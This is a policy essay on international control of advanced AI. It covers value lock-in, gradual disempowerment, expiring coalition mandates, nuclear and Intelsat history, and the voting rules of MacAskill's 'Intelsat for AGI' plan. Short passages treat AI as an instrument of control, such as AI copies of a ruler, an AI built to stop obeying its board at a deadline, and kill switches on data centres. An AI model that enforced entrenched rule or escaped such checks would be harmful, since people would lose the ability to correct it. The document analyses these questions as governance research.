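A coalition could preserve its rulers, its values or its institutions without preserving the other two. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate him closely, then putting copies of it in every post in the Politburo, the police and the army, which would lock in a ruler. An AI-enforced constitution would lock in an institution even if its leaders changed every four years.

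A coalition's values could outlast it if its members could design the minds that came after them. Most new minds might be AIs, and their makers could choose what those AIs cared about. A future dictatorship might need no secret police, because all its citizens would sincerely approve of it. Elections and term limits can remove a ruler, but they do little to change values that every voter has been designed to share.

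Well-meaning founders can entrench a harmful rule. The framers of the US Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and protected that rule from amendment until then. Congress passed a ban that took effect on the first permitted day. But the Constitution set no date for ending slavery itself, and ending it took a civil war. An AI that enforced the framers' original bargain might have prevented abolition.

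Today's democracies are probably making moral mistakes too, and they can't be sure which ones. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without a strong push to share their parents' views. A coalition that trained all its AIs to hold the views of 2030 could unintentionally lose that source of progress. Forethought points out that even a global democracy would not represent most beings with moral status, who include animals, digital minds and everyone not yet born. That is a good reason for the coalition to avoid permanent decisions about how to treat those beings.

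Outsiders could also be stuck with low status. Forethought recommends giving each member a fixed share of the votes, because under a one-person-one-vote system a country might use AGI to increase its population very quickly, for example with digital citizens, and seize power. But it acknowledges that fixed shares could eventually become very disproportionate. The UN Security Council already has this problem. Britain and France still have the permanent seats they received in 1945, India has none, and any permanent member can veto a change.

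Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries as a reason to keep some countries out. In it, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. This may justify caution about who gets a vote at the beginning, but it is a poor reason to exclude countries permanently, because attitudes change and people who are excluded can't help decide when attitudes have changed enough.

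### Competition can lock things in too

People could lose the ability to change course even if power stays divided. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes a power that takes over the world and enforces its values from competition that gradually selects whichever values spread best. The second outcome can happen without anyone choosing it, and it may be no easier to reverse than the first.

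*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a coup or a sudden jump in AI capability. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge lose out to companies that don't, and most people lose the income that gave businesses a reason to serve them.

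The same could happen to governments. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, who can no longer threaten it by striking. The companies could also use their wealth to push laws and public opinion towards more automation. Kulveit and colleagues think people might at first be richer than ever while losing influence over the economy. Later, people might struggle even to afford land and energy if AI systems could use both more profitably.

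One of Caplan's arguments for keeping many countries is that competition makes governments treat people well, because workers and investors would otherwise leave. But this works only while governments need the workers. Once governments no longer need them, competition could push governments to spend less on their people and more on AI.

A world authority could set common limits on automation, so that nobody lost out by keeping people involved. A coalition that was ahead but still had rivals could not set such limits, because it would be racing them. Even a coalition with no rivals would have little economic need for its citizens. Competition would no longer push it to neglect them, but their welfare would depend on its good intentions and on rules it could not easily change.

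The severity of the danger depends on whether AI replaces people in nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while important jobs still needed people, workers would keep some bargaining power. Societies would also have more time to notice a gradual loss of influence than a coup, although Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping such a loss.

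### Would a coalition hand power back?

One way to keep a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent is to give it an expiry date. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions should end after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. It cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, on the grounds that the earth belongs to the living. Interim terms also helped persuade other countries to join Intelsat, the US-led satellite consortium.

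Twenty years may be far too long to wait for a first review during an intelligence explosion. If research ran ten times faster, the coalition would govern during two centuries' worth of discoveries at the current pace before that review. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after a set amount of computation has been used. But better algorithms get more work out of the same computation, so the limit would need regular adjustment.

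Expiry dates have a mixed record. The 1933 law that let Hitler govern without parliament had a four-year limit, but by 1937 his party controlled the parliament that renewed it. In March 2020, three American surveillance powers that Congress had renewed several times lapsed because the House and Senate failed to agree on another extension. The American expiry date had an effect because renewal required the agreement of people who could refuse.

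Leaders who sincerely promise to step down might later have a strong reason to stay. Suppose they value staying in power at 100, stepping down safely at 60, and trying to stay but failing at 0. They will step down if their chance of staying successfully is below 60%. When they sign the agreement, other members still have strong armies and control essential chip factories, so that chance might be 30%. Twenty years later, after AI has replaced most soldiers and suppliers, it might be 90%.

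The agreement has to keep leaders' chance of successfully holding on to power low throughout the term. Their authority should end automatically unless several members vote to renew it. If a simple majority were enough, the United States could renew Forethought's proposed project alone with its 52% of the votes. Other members would also need enough independent power to enforce a vote against renewal. Making it safer to step down would help too, because leaders would then need better odds to justify trying to stay. Suppose they valued keeping power at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. Raising the value of a secure retirement from 60 to 95 would mean they would try to stay only if their chance of success was above 95%, rather than 60%.

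The coalition could also build its AI to stop obeying the governing board on the expiry date. This would use the same technology as permanent rule, but the AI would enforce a deadline instead of a constitution. The safeguard would work only if the board could not retrain the AI beforehand, which would also prevent the board from correcting a mistake. Members could reduce this problem by protecting only the expiry rule and letting the board change everything else.

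Some decisions could wait until people understood them better. Forethought suggests making any early decisions about the rights of AIs temporary and delaying large-scale use of resources in space, where a country that captured the sun's output would have about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight. But someone would have to enforce the delay, or the first country able to take those resources would make the decision by taking them.

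The agreement would also have to specify who takes over when the coalition's authority ends. If that authority lapsed with no successor, the members might go back to racing one another to develop advanced AI, and even the smaller members would have a reason to vote for another extension to prevent that.

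## What happened when a few states held a decisive technology?

The United States has twice led the world in a strategic technology and promised other countries a share in controlling it. It broke its promises to Britain about the atomic bomb, but it kept its promise to renegotiate its majority in Intelsat, the satellite consortium. In 1946 it also offered to hand the bomb to an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused.

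### What the nuclear monopoly bought

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. In the four years between, the United States was the only country with the bomb. It also had an economy undamaged by the war and nearly all the world's known uranium.

The United States got few concessions from Moscow while it alone had atomic bombs. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, the historian David Holloway describes how Stalin responded with a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, Soviet diplomats became more stubborn because Stalin feared that any compromise would look weak and invite more pressure. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, although these planes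 could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted until May 1949.

Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more cautious about starting a war but also less willing to compromise. The bomb gave American leaders the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. The American monopoly therefore did more to help the United States protect its allies than to change Soviet behavior.

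One reason was that the United States had so few bombs. It had 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). A 1949 military study concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might strengthen the population's will to fight, according to Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000). American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun most of Western Europe anyway, so sole possession of the bomb was far from a decisive strategic advantage.

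### Why the monopoly ended sooner than expected

American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb varied widely.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected wait or date |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science | September 1944 | Other countries could catch up within four years |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps six years |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
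| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The CIA's earliest date for a Soviet bomb was still ten months too late. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, points out that people with more secret information tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew his organisation controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and most other forecasters didn't know this. But few people had looked for uranium before the war, and it turned out to be fairly common. Groves also judged the Soviet economy by what it could do in normal circumstances, whereas Stalin was willing to deprive civilian industry of resources and strip factories from Eastern Europe to get the bomb.

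The uranium shortage slowed the Soviet project considerably, so controlling a scarce input had some value. But Groves was wrong to treat a delay as a barrier. Officials who know exactly how dependent China is on foreign chip-making machines could make the same mistake today.

Gordin also found that forecasters kept saying "five years" as the years went by, and rarely said whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. A forecast of how long an AI lead will last is similarly ambiguous if the forecaster doesn't say which capability the rival has to match.

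### Why the United States did not attack

After 1945 the United States was about to lose its nuclear advantage, so this history is a test of whether a leading state will attack a rival that is catching up.

Several senior American defense officials wanted a preventive war. Gentile describes an official report on the 1946 atomic tests which argued that the United States must be ready to strike before an enemy could seriously damage it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to Truman with those paragraphs bracketed for his attention. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly proposed "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The air force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of the Air War College that year after he recommended preventive war in an interview.

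Preventive war never became American policy. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against relying on such recollections, because Truman later described the period as if deterrence had always been the aim, when American war plans before 1950 were mainly about winning a war.

Zaidi and Dafoe give more practical reasons. The public was tired of war, the armed forces had shrunk, and planners did not know where many of the targets were. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate that a general war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens and left much of Europe under Soviet occupation for at least a year. Officials were also so confident in their lead that many opposed a programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

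A weak American arsenal can't fully explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. The United States had more than 100 bombs in 1949, while Holloway reports that the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a third bomb until late December. Talk of preventive war grew after that, but Truman still did not order one. The prospect of losing Western Europe probably mattered as much as the number of bombs.

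American complacency about the Soviet nuclear program seems to have helped keep the peace. Zaidi and Dafoe think an attack would have been more likely if American leaders had known how close the Soviet Union was to building a bomb and where its facilities were. Inspectors would make war less likely if they could assure a leading AI coalition that its rival was far behind, but they might find that the rival was three months from catching up.

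The only nuclear attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, took place when nobody could retaliate. Later US presidents had far more weapons but did not use them. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes from a historical review that no president facing a real prospect of nuclear war believed dominance was achievable or safe. But nearly all of those presidents faced an opponent that could hit back, so their restraint is weak evidence of how a coalition would behave once it could disarm its rivals.

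### American promises to Britain

Britain was ahead in bomb research in 1941, when President Roosevelt suggested a joint project. Churchill took about two months to reply, and the two programmes stayed separate. By 1943 the American one was much larger, and Britain had to negotiate its way in as a junior partner.

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the resulting deal in secret on 19 August 1943. Under the text reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or share information about it. The American president would decide what commercial benefits Britain could have after the war. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Its members would exchange information completely, but access to the large plants would depend on later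 arrangements. Groves used this vagueness to keep British scientists away from much of the work.

Britain used its say over the bomb once, on 4 July 1945, when its representative on the Combined Policy Committee formally agreed to an atomic attack on Japan. Since Britain supported it, its agreement doesn't show whether a British refusal would have stopped the attack.

In September 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both countries agreed to end it. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the American copy of this agreement went missing because someone had filed it with naval papers. In November 1945 Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, agreed to replace "mutual consent" with "prior consultation". Congress, which had seen none of these agreements, then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, or McMahon Act. The act ended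 technical cooperation and even prevented British scientists from reading papers they had written themselves.

Part of the problem was that Roosevelt had made promises that Congress did not know about and had no obligation to keep. A coalition could avoid this by having its members' legislatures ratify a public treaty. A loss of leverage like Britain's would be harder to deal with. By 1946 the Americans had working factories and bombs and no longer needed British scientists. Britain still had a claim to uranium from the Belgian Congo, but in January 1948 it let the United States have most of that ore and gave up its remaining say over the bomb's use in return for limited technical information.

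Britain's loss of its say over American use of the bomb mattered in November 1950, when Truman gave reporters the impression that he might use it in Korea. Attlee flew to Washington for reassurance. The official statement afterwards said only that Truman hoped never to use the bomb and wanted to keep Attlee informed.

Britain regained access to American nuclear secrets by showing that it could build weapons without American help. It decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, tested one in October 1952, and tested hydrogen bombs in 1957. The next year, the United States signed a weapons-information agreement with Britain that both countries still rely on. Most members of an AI coalition would struggle to do the same if the leader cut them off, because they have too few advanced chips to train their own frontier model.

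Temporary restrictions can also last a long time. The stated aim of Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) was to share industrial information once the world had "effective and enforceable safeguards" against military use. Congress has since added exceptions, beginning with US Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951). But OpenJurist's *42 USC 2161* contains nearly the same condition, so the restriction on sharing is still law about 80 years later.

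### The Baruch Plan

While Congress was cutting off Britain, Truman's government was offering to give up the bomb. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear activity. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

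The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN's new atomic commission on 14 June. Williams (2005) quotes his opening line: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." Baruch wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, and he wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect them. The authority would begin by surveying Soviet uranium, and the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage.

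Five days later the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. In December the commission approved the American plan ten to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended the plan.

Under the American plan, the United States could have learned where Soviet uranium was and then withdrawn, keeping its bombs and factories. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only "two cards", its uranium reserves and its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to show both at the start. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own.

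Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better order would have solved this. They find it hard to imagine inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival. Inspectors could have revealed targets for an American attack, and Stalin did not want foreigners looking around his country in any case. They describe the plan's failure as "overdetermined", meaning several causes would each have been enough to produce it.

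The veto was nearly irrelevant, as Acheson recognised at the time, although some critics blame the failure of the talks on Baruch's changes, especially his insistence on removing it. If a great power broke the agreement, the others could go to war or do nothing, whatever the voting rules were. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. Many American officials saw the bomb as their answer to the much larger Soviet army, and American factories kept producing bombs throughout the talks.

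Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required very different circumstances. If Stalin had died in late 1945, for instance, his successors might have been more accommodating. The two countries might also have found a fair exchange more easily if they had been equally strong. Seeking a large lead before making an offer, as Aschenbrenner suggests doing with AI, could therefore make a fair exchange harder to find. But Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

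Researchers disagree about what AI policymakers should learn from the plan's failure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that most treat it as a cautionary lesson, although some want to revive the idea of international ownership. Signore Galilei's essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that limited, targeted controls may be more feasible than a powerful monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which the United Nations created in 1957, had inspectors but did not own anyone's mines or bombs.

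### Sharing the bomb within NATO

By the late 1950s, the United States was putting nuclear weapons in allied countries under "dual-key" arrangements. For the 60 Thor missiles it stationed in Britain from 1959 to 1963, a British officer held the key that launched the missile and an American officer held the one that armed the warhead. Each government could therefore prevent a launch, but Britain's key gave it no control over the thousands of American weapons kept elsewhere.

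Dual control also depended on physical safeguards. When members of Congress visited NATO bases in 1960, they found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by a lone American sentry. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe. A joint AI project would need something similar, such as chips that run the model only when several members approve.

The United States also proposed a jointly owned fleet of 25 ships with mixed crews and 200 nuclear missiles. The allies would have paid for weapons that they could not fire without American permission. President Johnson let the plan die in the mid-1960s. In December 1966, NATO instead set up the Nuclear Planning Group, where defence ministers discuss targets, deployments and the circumstances in which the alliance might use nuclear weapons. The US president still decides whether to use American weapons.

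Consultation can fail when the stakes are highest. To end the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey without asking the Turkish government. The deal probably made everyone safer, including Turkey, but it shows that a leader may bargain with an ally's interests in an emergency. Even so, the sharing arrangements helped persuade West Germany and others not to build their own bombs, because they offered protection and some influence at much less expense.

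### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states official. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections. In return, they would get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

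About 190 states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though it recognizes only five of them as nuclear-weapon states, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

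The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Most countries had no bomb programme to give up, and the United States pressured South Korea and Taiwan into stopping theirs in the 1970s. But the treaty gave countries a reason to forgo the bomb, because their neighbours were making the same promise and inspectors could check it. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before joining in 1991.

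The five nuclear states have only partly kept their side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, but none of the five has disarmed. Ukraine joined the treaty in 1994 after agreeing to return the Soviet warheads on its territory, although Moscow had kept operational control of them. Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and Russia invaded in 2014. Forethought would like an AI coalition to reassure other countries about their sovereignty, but those countries will remember that Russia broke its promise to Ukraine.

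Sharing the benefits of a dangerous technology can also spread the danger. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech led to a bargain, described in *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022), in which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology and other countries gave up nuclear weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

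Countries that hold back would give up more under a similar treaty for AI. Most of them lose little by not having nuclear weapons, since these have no civilian use. But a country that gave up training advanced AI might have to buy much of the labour for its future economy from the countries that had not. Access to AI services would therefore have to be much more generous and dependable than nuclear assistance has been.

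### Why the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat

The United States could probably have built a global satellite network alone. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957, but the Americans were well ahead in communications satellites. But in 1964 they signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to create Intelsat, through which members would jointly own the network. Members invested money and received satellite service, a share of the returns and free access to the technology. Each member's voting share depended on its expected use of the network, which favoured the United States because Americans made so many long-distance calls.

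| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, in force from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the vote | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Management | COMSAT, an American private company | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 |
| Separate satellite systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a set procedure |
| Assembly with one vote per country | No | Yes |

The interim rules gave the allies more influence than their share of the vote alone would have. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the support of the United States and of other members with at least 12.5% of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over a budget, contract or launch, the threshold fell to 8.5%, which let the United States go ahead with the support of those three countries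 alone. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Forethought argues that sharing control of the satellite network served American aims in the Cold War. The United States wanted to win over developing countries, and imposing a network on them would have undermined that effort. It also needed foreign governments to host ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. At home, it wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served mainly rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they accepted American control for the time being in exchange for a promise to renegotiate.

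The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat on terms it had largely expected. Everyone thought its technological lead would shrink, so its negotiators wanted control while the most important choices, such as what kind of satellite to use, were still open. Intelsat had global coverage in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, began in 1971 and stayed small.

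US allies had real votes in Intelsat, the international communications satellite organization, but the United States could limit what they did outside Intelsat as long as it controlled the only rockets available to them. In the early 1970s, it would launch the Franco-German Symphonie satellites only if they did not compete with Intelsat commercially. European governments responded by building their own launcher, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

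The contrast with Britain's experience after 1945 suggests when a leader is likely to keep its promises. Congress had approved the idea of an international satellite system in a public law, and the United States needed its partners for as long as the network operated. Losing its majority also did little to threaten its security, because the American military used separate satellites for secret communications. An AI coalition could copy the public treaty, but its leader would give up much more by losing a majority vote over a superintelligence than the United States did by losing one over telephone calls.

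### Where AI is different

Soviet spies supplied detailed information about the American bomb, yet the Soviet Union spent four years finding uranium and building reactors. A thief who already had enough chips could run a stolen AI model immediately.

Inspectors can also control nuclear weapons more easily than AI because, as *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes, nuclear energy depends on well-defined techniques and specific materials that only some places have. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and they are probably harder to make than uranium is to find. But the computing power needed for a given AI capability shrinks sixfold every year, unlike the amount of uranium in a bomb, so an inspector looking for large data centres would have to keep lowering the size that counted as dangerous.

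Governments owned the early nuclear industry, whereas private companies lead in AI and already sell it around the world. Truman could offer to hand over America's bombs, but a president who wanted to hand over frontier AI would first have to take it from several of the world's most valuable companies. Private companies had a larger role in satellites than in nuclear technology, but the US government created COMSAT before AT&T had a working global network, and governments had decades of experience regulating telephone companies.

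Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, more warheads add little to its security. But Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful, so two AI powers might never feel safe enough to stop competing. Policymakers in 1946 had also seen photographs of Hiroshima, while many of the worst dangers of AI are still theoretical.

The biggest difference between AI and nuclear weapons may be that AI could speed up AI research and so widen the leader's advantage. The 13 bombs America had in 1947 did not help it build more, and the Soviet Union steadily caught up. Intelsat's partners accepted nine years under an American majority because they expected to be in a stronger position when they renegotiated. If an intelligence explosion happened during a similar interim period, an AI coalition's junior members would be in a much weaker position when they renegotiated.

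## Can allies restrain the strongest member?

The United States kept its promise to its Intelsat partners partly because it needed them for as long as the network operated, but it cut Britain out of the bomb programme once it could manage without British physicists. The smaller members of an AI coalition would therefore want to stay indispensable, or to have a physical way to stop the United States from using the AI without their consent. William MacAskill's plan for a joint project, "Intelsat for AGI", is meant to provide both. Its voting rules protect allies in a few major decisions, but a gap in the draft treaty could let the United States make even those decisions alone.

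### Why a leader might limit its own power

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry asked why the winner of a great war would accept limits on its power. The winner can force its wishes on weaker states, but doing so uses up resources, and its advantage will probably shrink. It can instead offer them institutions whose rules apply to everyone, including itself. The weaker states then have less reason to fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them. The winner gets their cooperation with less use of force, along with rules that still favour it after it has declined. Ikenberry's best example is the United States after 1945. He thought such offers were more credible from democracies, because foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their legislatures.

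The argument depends on the leader expecting to decline. Suppose, for illustration, that without an agreement a leader would get 80 out of 100 now and 50 later, or 130 in total. An agreement that gave it 70 in both periods would be worth 140, so it should sign. But if it expected an intelligence explosion to give it 95 later instead of 50, going without the agreement would be worth 175, so it should refuse. If it puts the chance of such an explosion at p and otherwise expects to decline, refusing is worth 130 + 45p, so it should sign only if p is below about 22%.

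This suggests that allies should ask for binding limits early, while American leaders still doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming. MacAskill thinks almost the opposite, that an international project is more likely if American leaders take an explosion seriously, because allies would then make more extreme threats and Washington would concede more to avoid them. Both effects seem plausible. As an explosion approached, allies would become more desperate for a share of control, and the United States would lose more by granting it.

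Daniel Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) argues that people are in danger both under anarchy, where nobody can stop their neighbours from attacking them, and under hierarchy, where nobody can stop their ruler. Deudney's alternative is "negarchy", in which the members of a union can restrain one another but none can rule the rest. His main example is the United States before the Civil War. The states gave up the right to fight one another but kept their own militias, and the federal army, with only about 16,000 soldiers in 1860, was too small for a president to abolish the states by force.

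The American union also shows how mutual restraint can fail. Eleven southern states left in 1860 and 1861, and it took a war to bring them back. But while the system lasted, it relied on weapons being spread among state militias as well as on a constitution. In an AI coalition, voting rules would correspond to the constitution, and control over chips and model weights would correspond to the militias.

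A member can restrain the leader only if it can detect a breach, respond before the breach succeeds and survive the leader's retaliation. Suppose an ally has an 80% chance of noticing that American officials have secretly changed the AI's instructions, a 50% chance of then being able to act in time, and a 50% chance of daring to act if it can. The check would work only 20% of the time.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

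Forethought published the plan in January 2026. MacAskill made it very concrete so that people could criticise it, and expects many of the details to be wrong.

Nine countries would found the project. Five of the founders, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making chips. Taiwan is also essential, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan could still buy shares as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in exchange for chip factories. China, the European Union, other governments and companies worth more than $1 trillion could also join as non-founding members.

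The equity would be divided like this:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Non-founding members, who buy in stages | 23% |

Members would invest money or supply goods and services. In return they would get a share of the profits, the right to buy frontier chips and some influence over decisions. They would also agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved it and could verify that the model would not be able to automate much AI research.

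The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because he wants the project to be far enough ahead to stop when it needs to.

A country that stayed outside could remain in good standing by not attacking members or training such large models without permission. It would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and of newly valuable resources, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

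Countries in good standing would split half of their 10% equally and the other half by population. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9%, half the average smaller founder's share. MacAskill acknowledges that his choice of founders is unjust to most of the world.

These terms would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first.

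Washington would keep control of most decisions while gaining partners to share the cost, a more secure supply of chips, and foreign researchers who might refuse to help build an AI that only the United States controlled. MacAskill argues that since the United States would give up so little under the plan, the allies' threats "might not even need to be particularly credible". That may be true, but an agreement that Washington accepts for this reason will not restrain it much.

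MacAskill has become more hesitant about the whole idea, for two reasons he gives in the footnotes to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another copy of the same proposal. He now thinks a software-only intelligence explosion is more likely to be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment. Both would weaken the case for replacing competing companies with a joint project.

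### Counting the votes

Votes depend on equity, and most matters need only a simple majority. If every share carried a vote, the United States could decide those matters alone with its 52%.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and, according to MacAskill's summary of the plan, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to place on its values, when to deploy it or release its weights, whom to exclude, and whether to amend the treaty.

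The other members together have at most 48% of the vote, so the United States can veto any major decision. To pass one, it needs the support of at least five of the eight other founders, so any four of them can block it. The United States also needs another 14.7 percentage points of the vote. The other founders have only 15 points between them, so if even one with an average share objected, the United States would need some votes from non-founding members.

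But the draft treaty in the appendix to MacAskill's proposal leaves out the rule about founders and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The American share of the votes may be well above 52%, because some of the equity held by others carries no votes. Companies can own equity but can't vote. Non-members in good standing presumably can't vote either, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for member countries and gives these non-members only a share of the profits.

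| Who buys the 23% for sale | American votes if the reserved 10% can vote | American votes if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Only countries | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Half countries, half companies | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Only companies | 67.5% | 77.6% |

In the bottom row, the United States has more than two-thirds of the votes and could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. It would reach that majority once companies owned 22% of the equity, or 12% if the reserved shares had no votes. Companies may well buy that much, because a few of the largest have more money to invest than most governments. The United States could also have this majority at the start, before anyone has bought the 23%.

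The founders could fix this by putting the six-of-nine rule in the treaty or by capping American votes at 52% of the total, however many shares companies bought. Without one of these changes, an ally that joined because of MacAskill's summary could find that it had no real vote.

Even the stricter rule would give allies more power to prevent changes than to demand them. Four founders could stop the United States from deploying a new model, but they couldn't make it pause a training run already under way. The project's safety policy, approved by two-thirds of the votes, could set out in advance when a pause is required. Otherwise, a simple majority would decide whether to keep going. Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States could veto any penalty for its own violations.

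Allies would also have to resist pressure before a vote. Suppose each of the eight has an independent 20% chance of giving in when the United States threatens to withdraw military protection or access to AI. The chance that at least five give in is then about 1%. If each has a 50% chance of giving in, the chance that at least five do rises to 36%, and at 80% it is 94%. The same voting rule can therefore be a strong or very weak check, depending on how much the allies rely on the United States for other things.

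### Is a coalition safer than its strongest member?

The main argument for including several democracies is that a majority of them is unlikely to turn authoritarian. Suppose nine members have equal votes and each has an independent 10% chance of becoming authoritarian while the project lasts. The chance that a majority do is about 0.09%.

If one member has a majority of the votes, the chance that an authoritarian government controls ordinary decisions goes back up to 10%. For major decisions, the chance that an authoritarian United States could get its way without persuading any democracy is about 0.004%, because the six-of-nine rule would require at least five other authoritarian founders.

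These figures are too optimistic because democracies influence one another and face many of the same pressures. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a worldwide shock, such as a depression or a wave of AI propaganda, that gives each member a 60% chance of turning authoritarian. Without a shock, each has a 7.4% chance. Each member's overall risk is still 10%, but the chance that at least five of the nine turn authoritarian rises to 3.7%, about 40 times as high as before. V-Dem finds that democracy is weakening in both Britain and the United States, which suggests that such shared pressures are a realistic concern.

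A government might also ignore the vote. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, where American soldiers or officials could seize them. If an authoritarian American government had a 50% chance of succeeding, the risk from seizure alone would be 5%, even if the other eight members stayed democratic. Adding a tenth or eleventh democracy would barely reduce that risk, so MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards.

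### Kill switches and split weights

Under Forethought's plan, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. If the United States tried to take control of a finished AGI, its allies could turn the AGI off.

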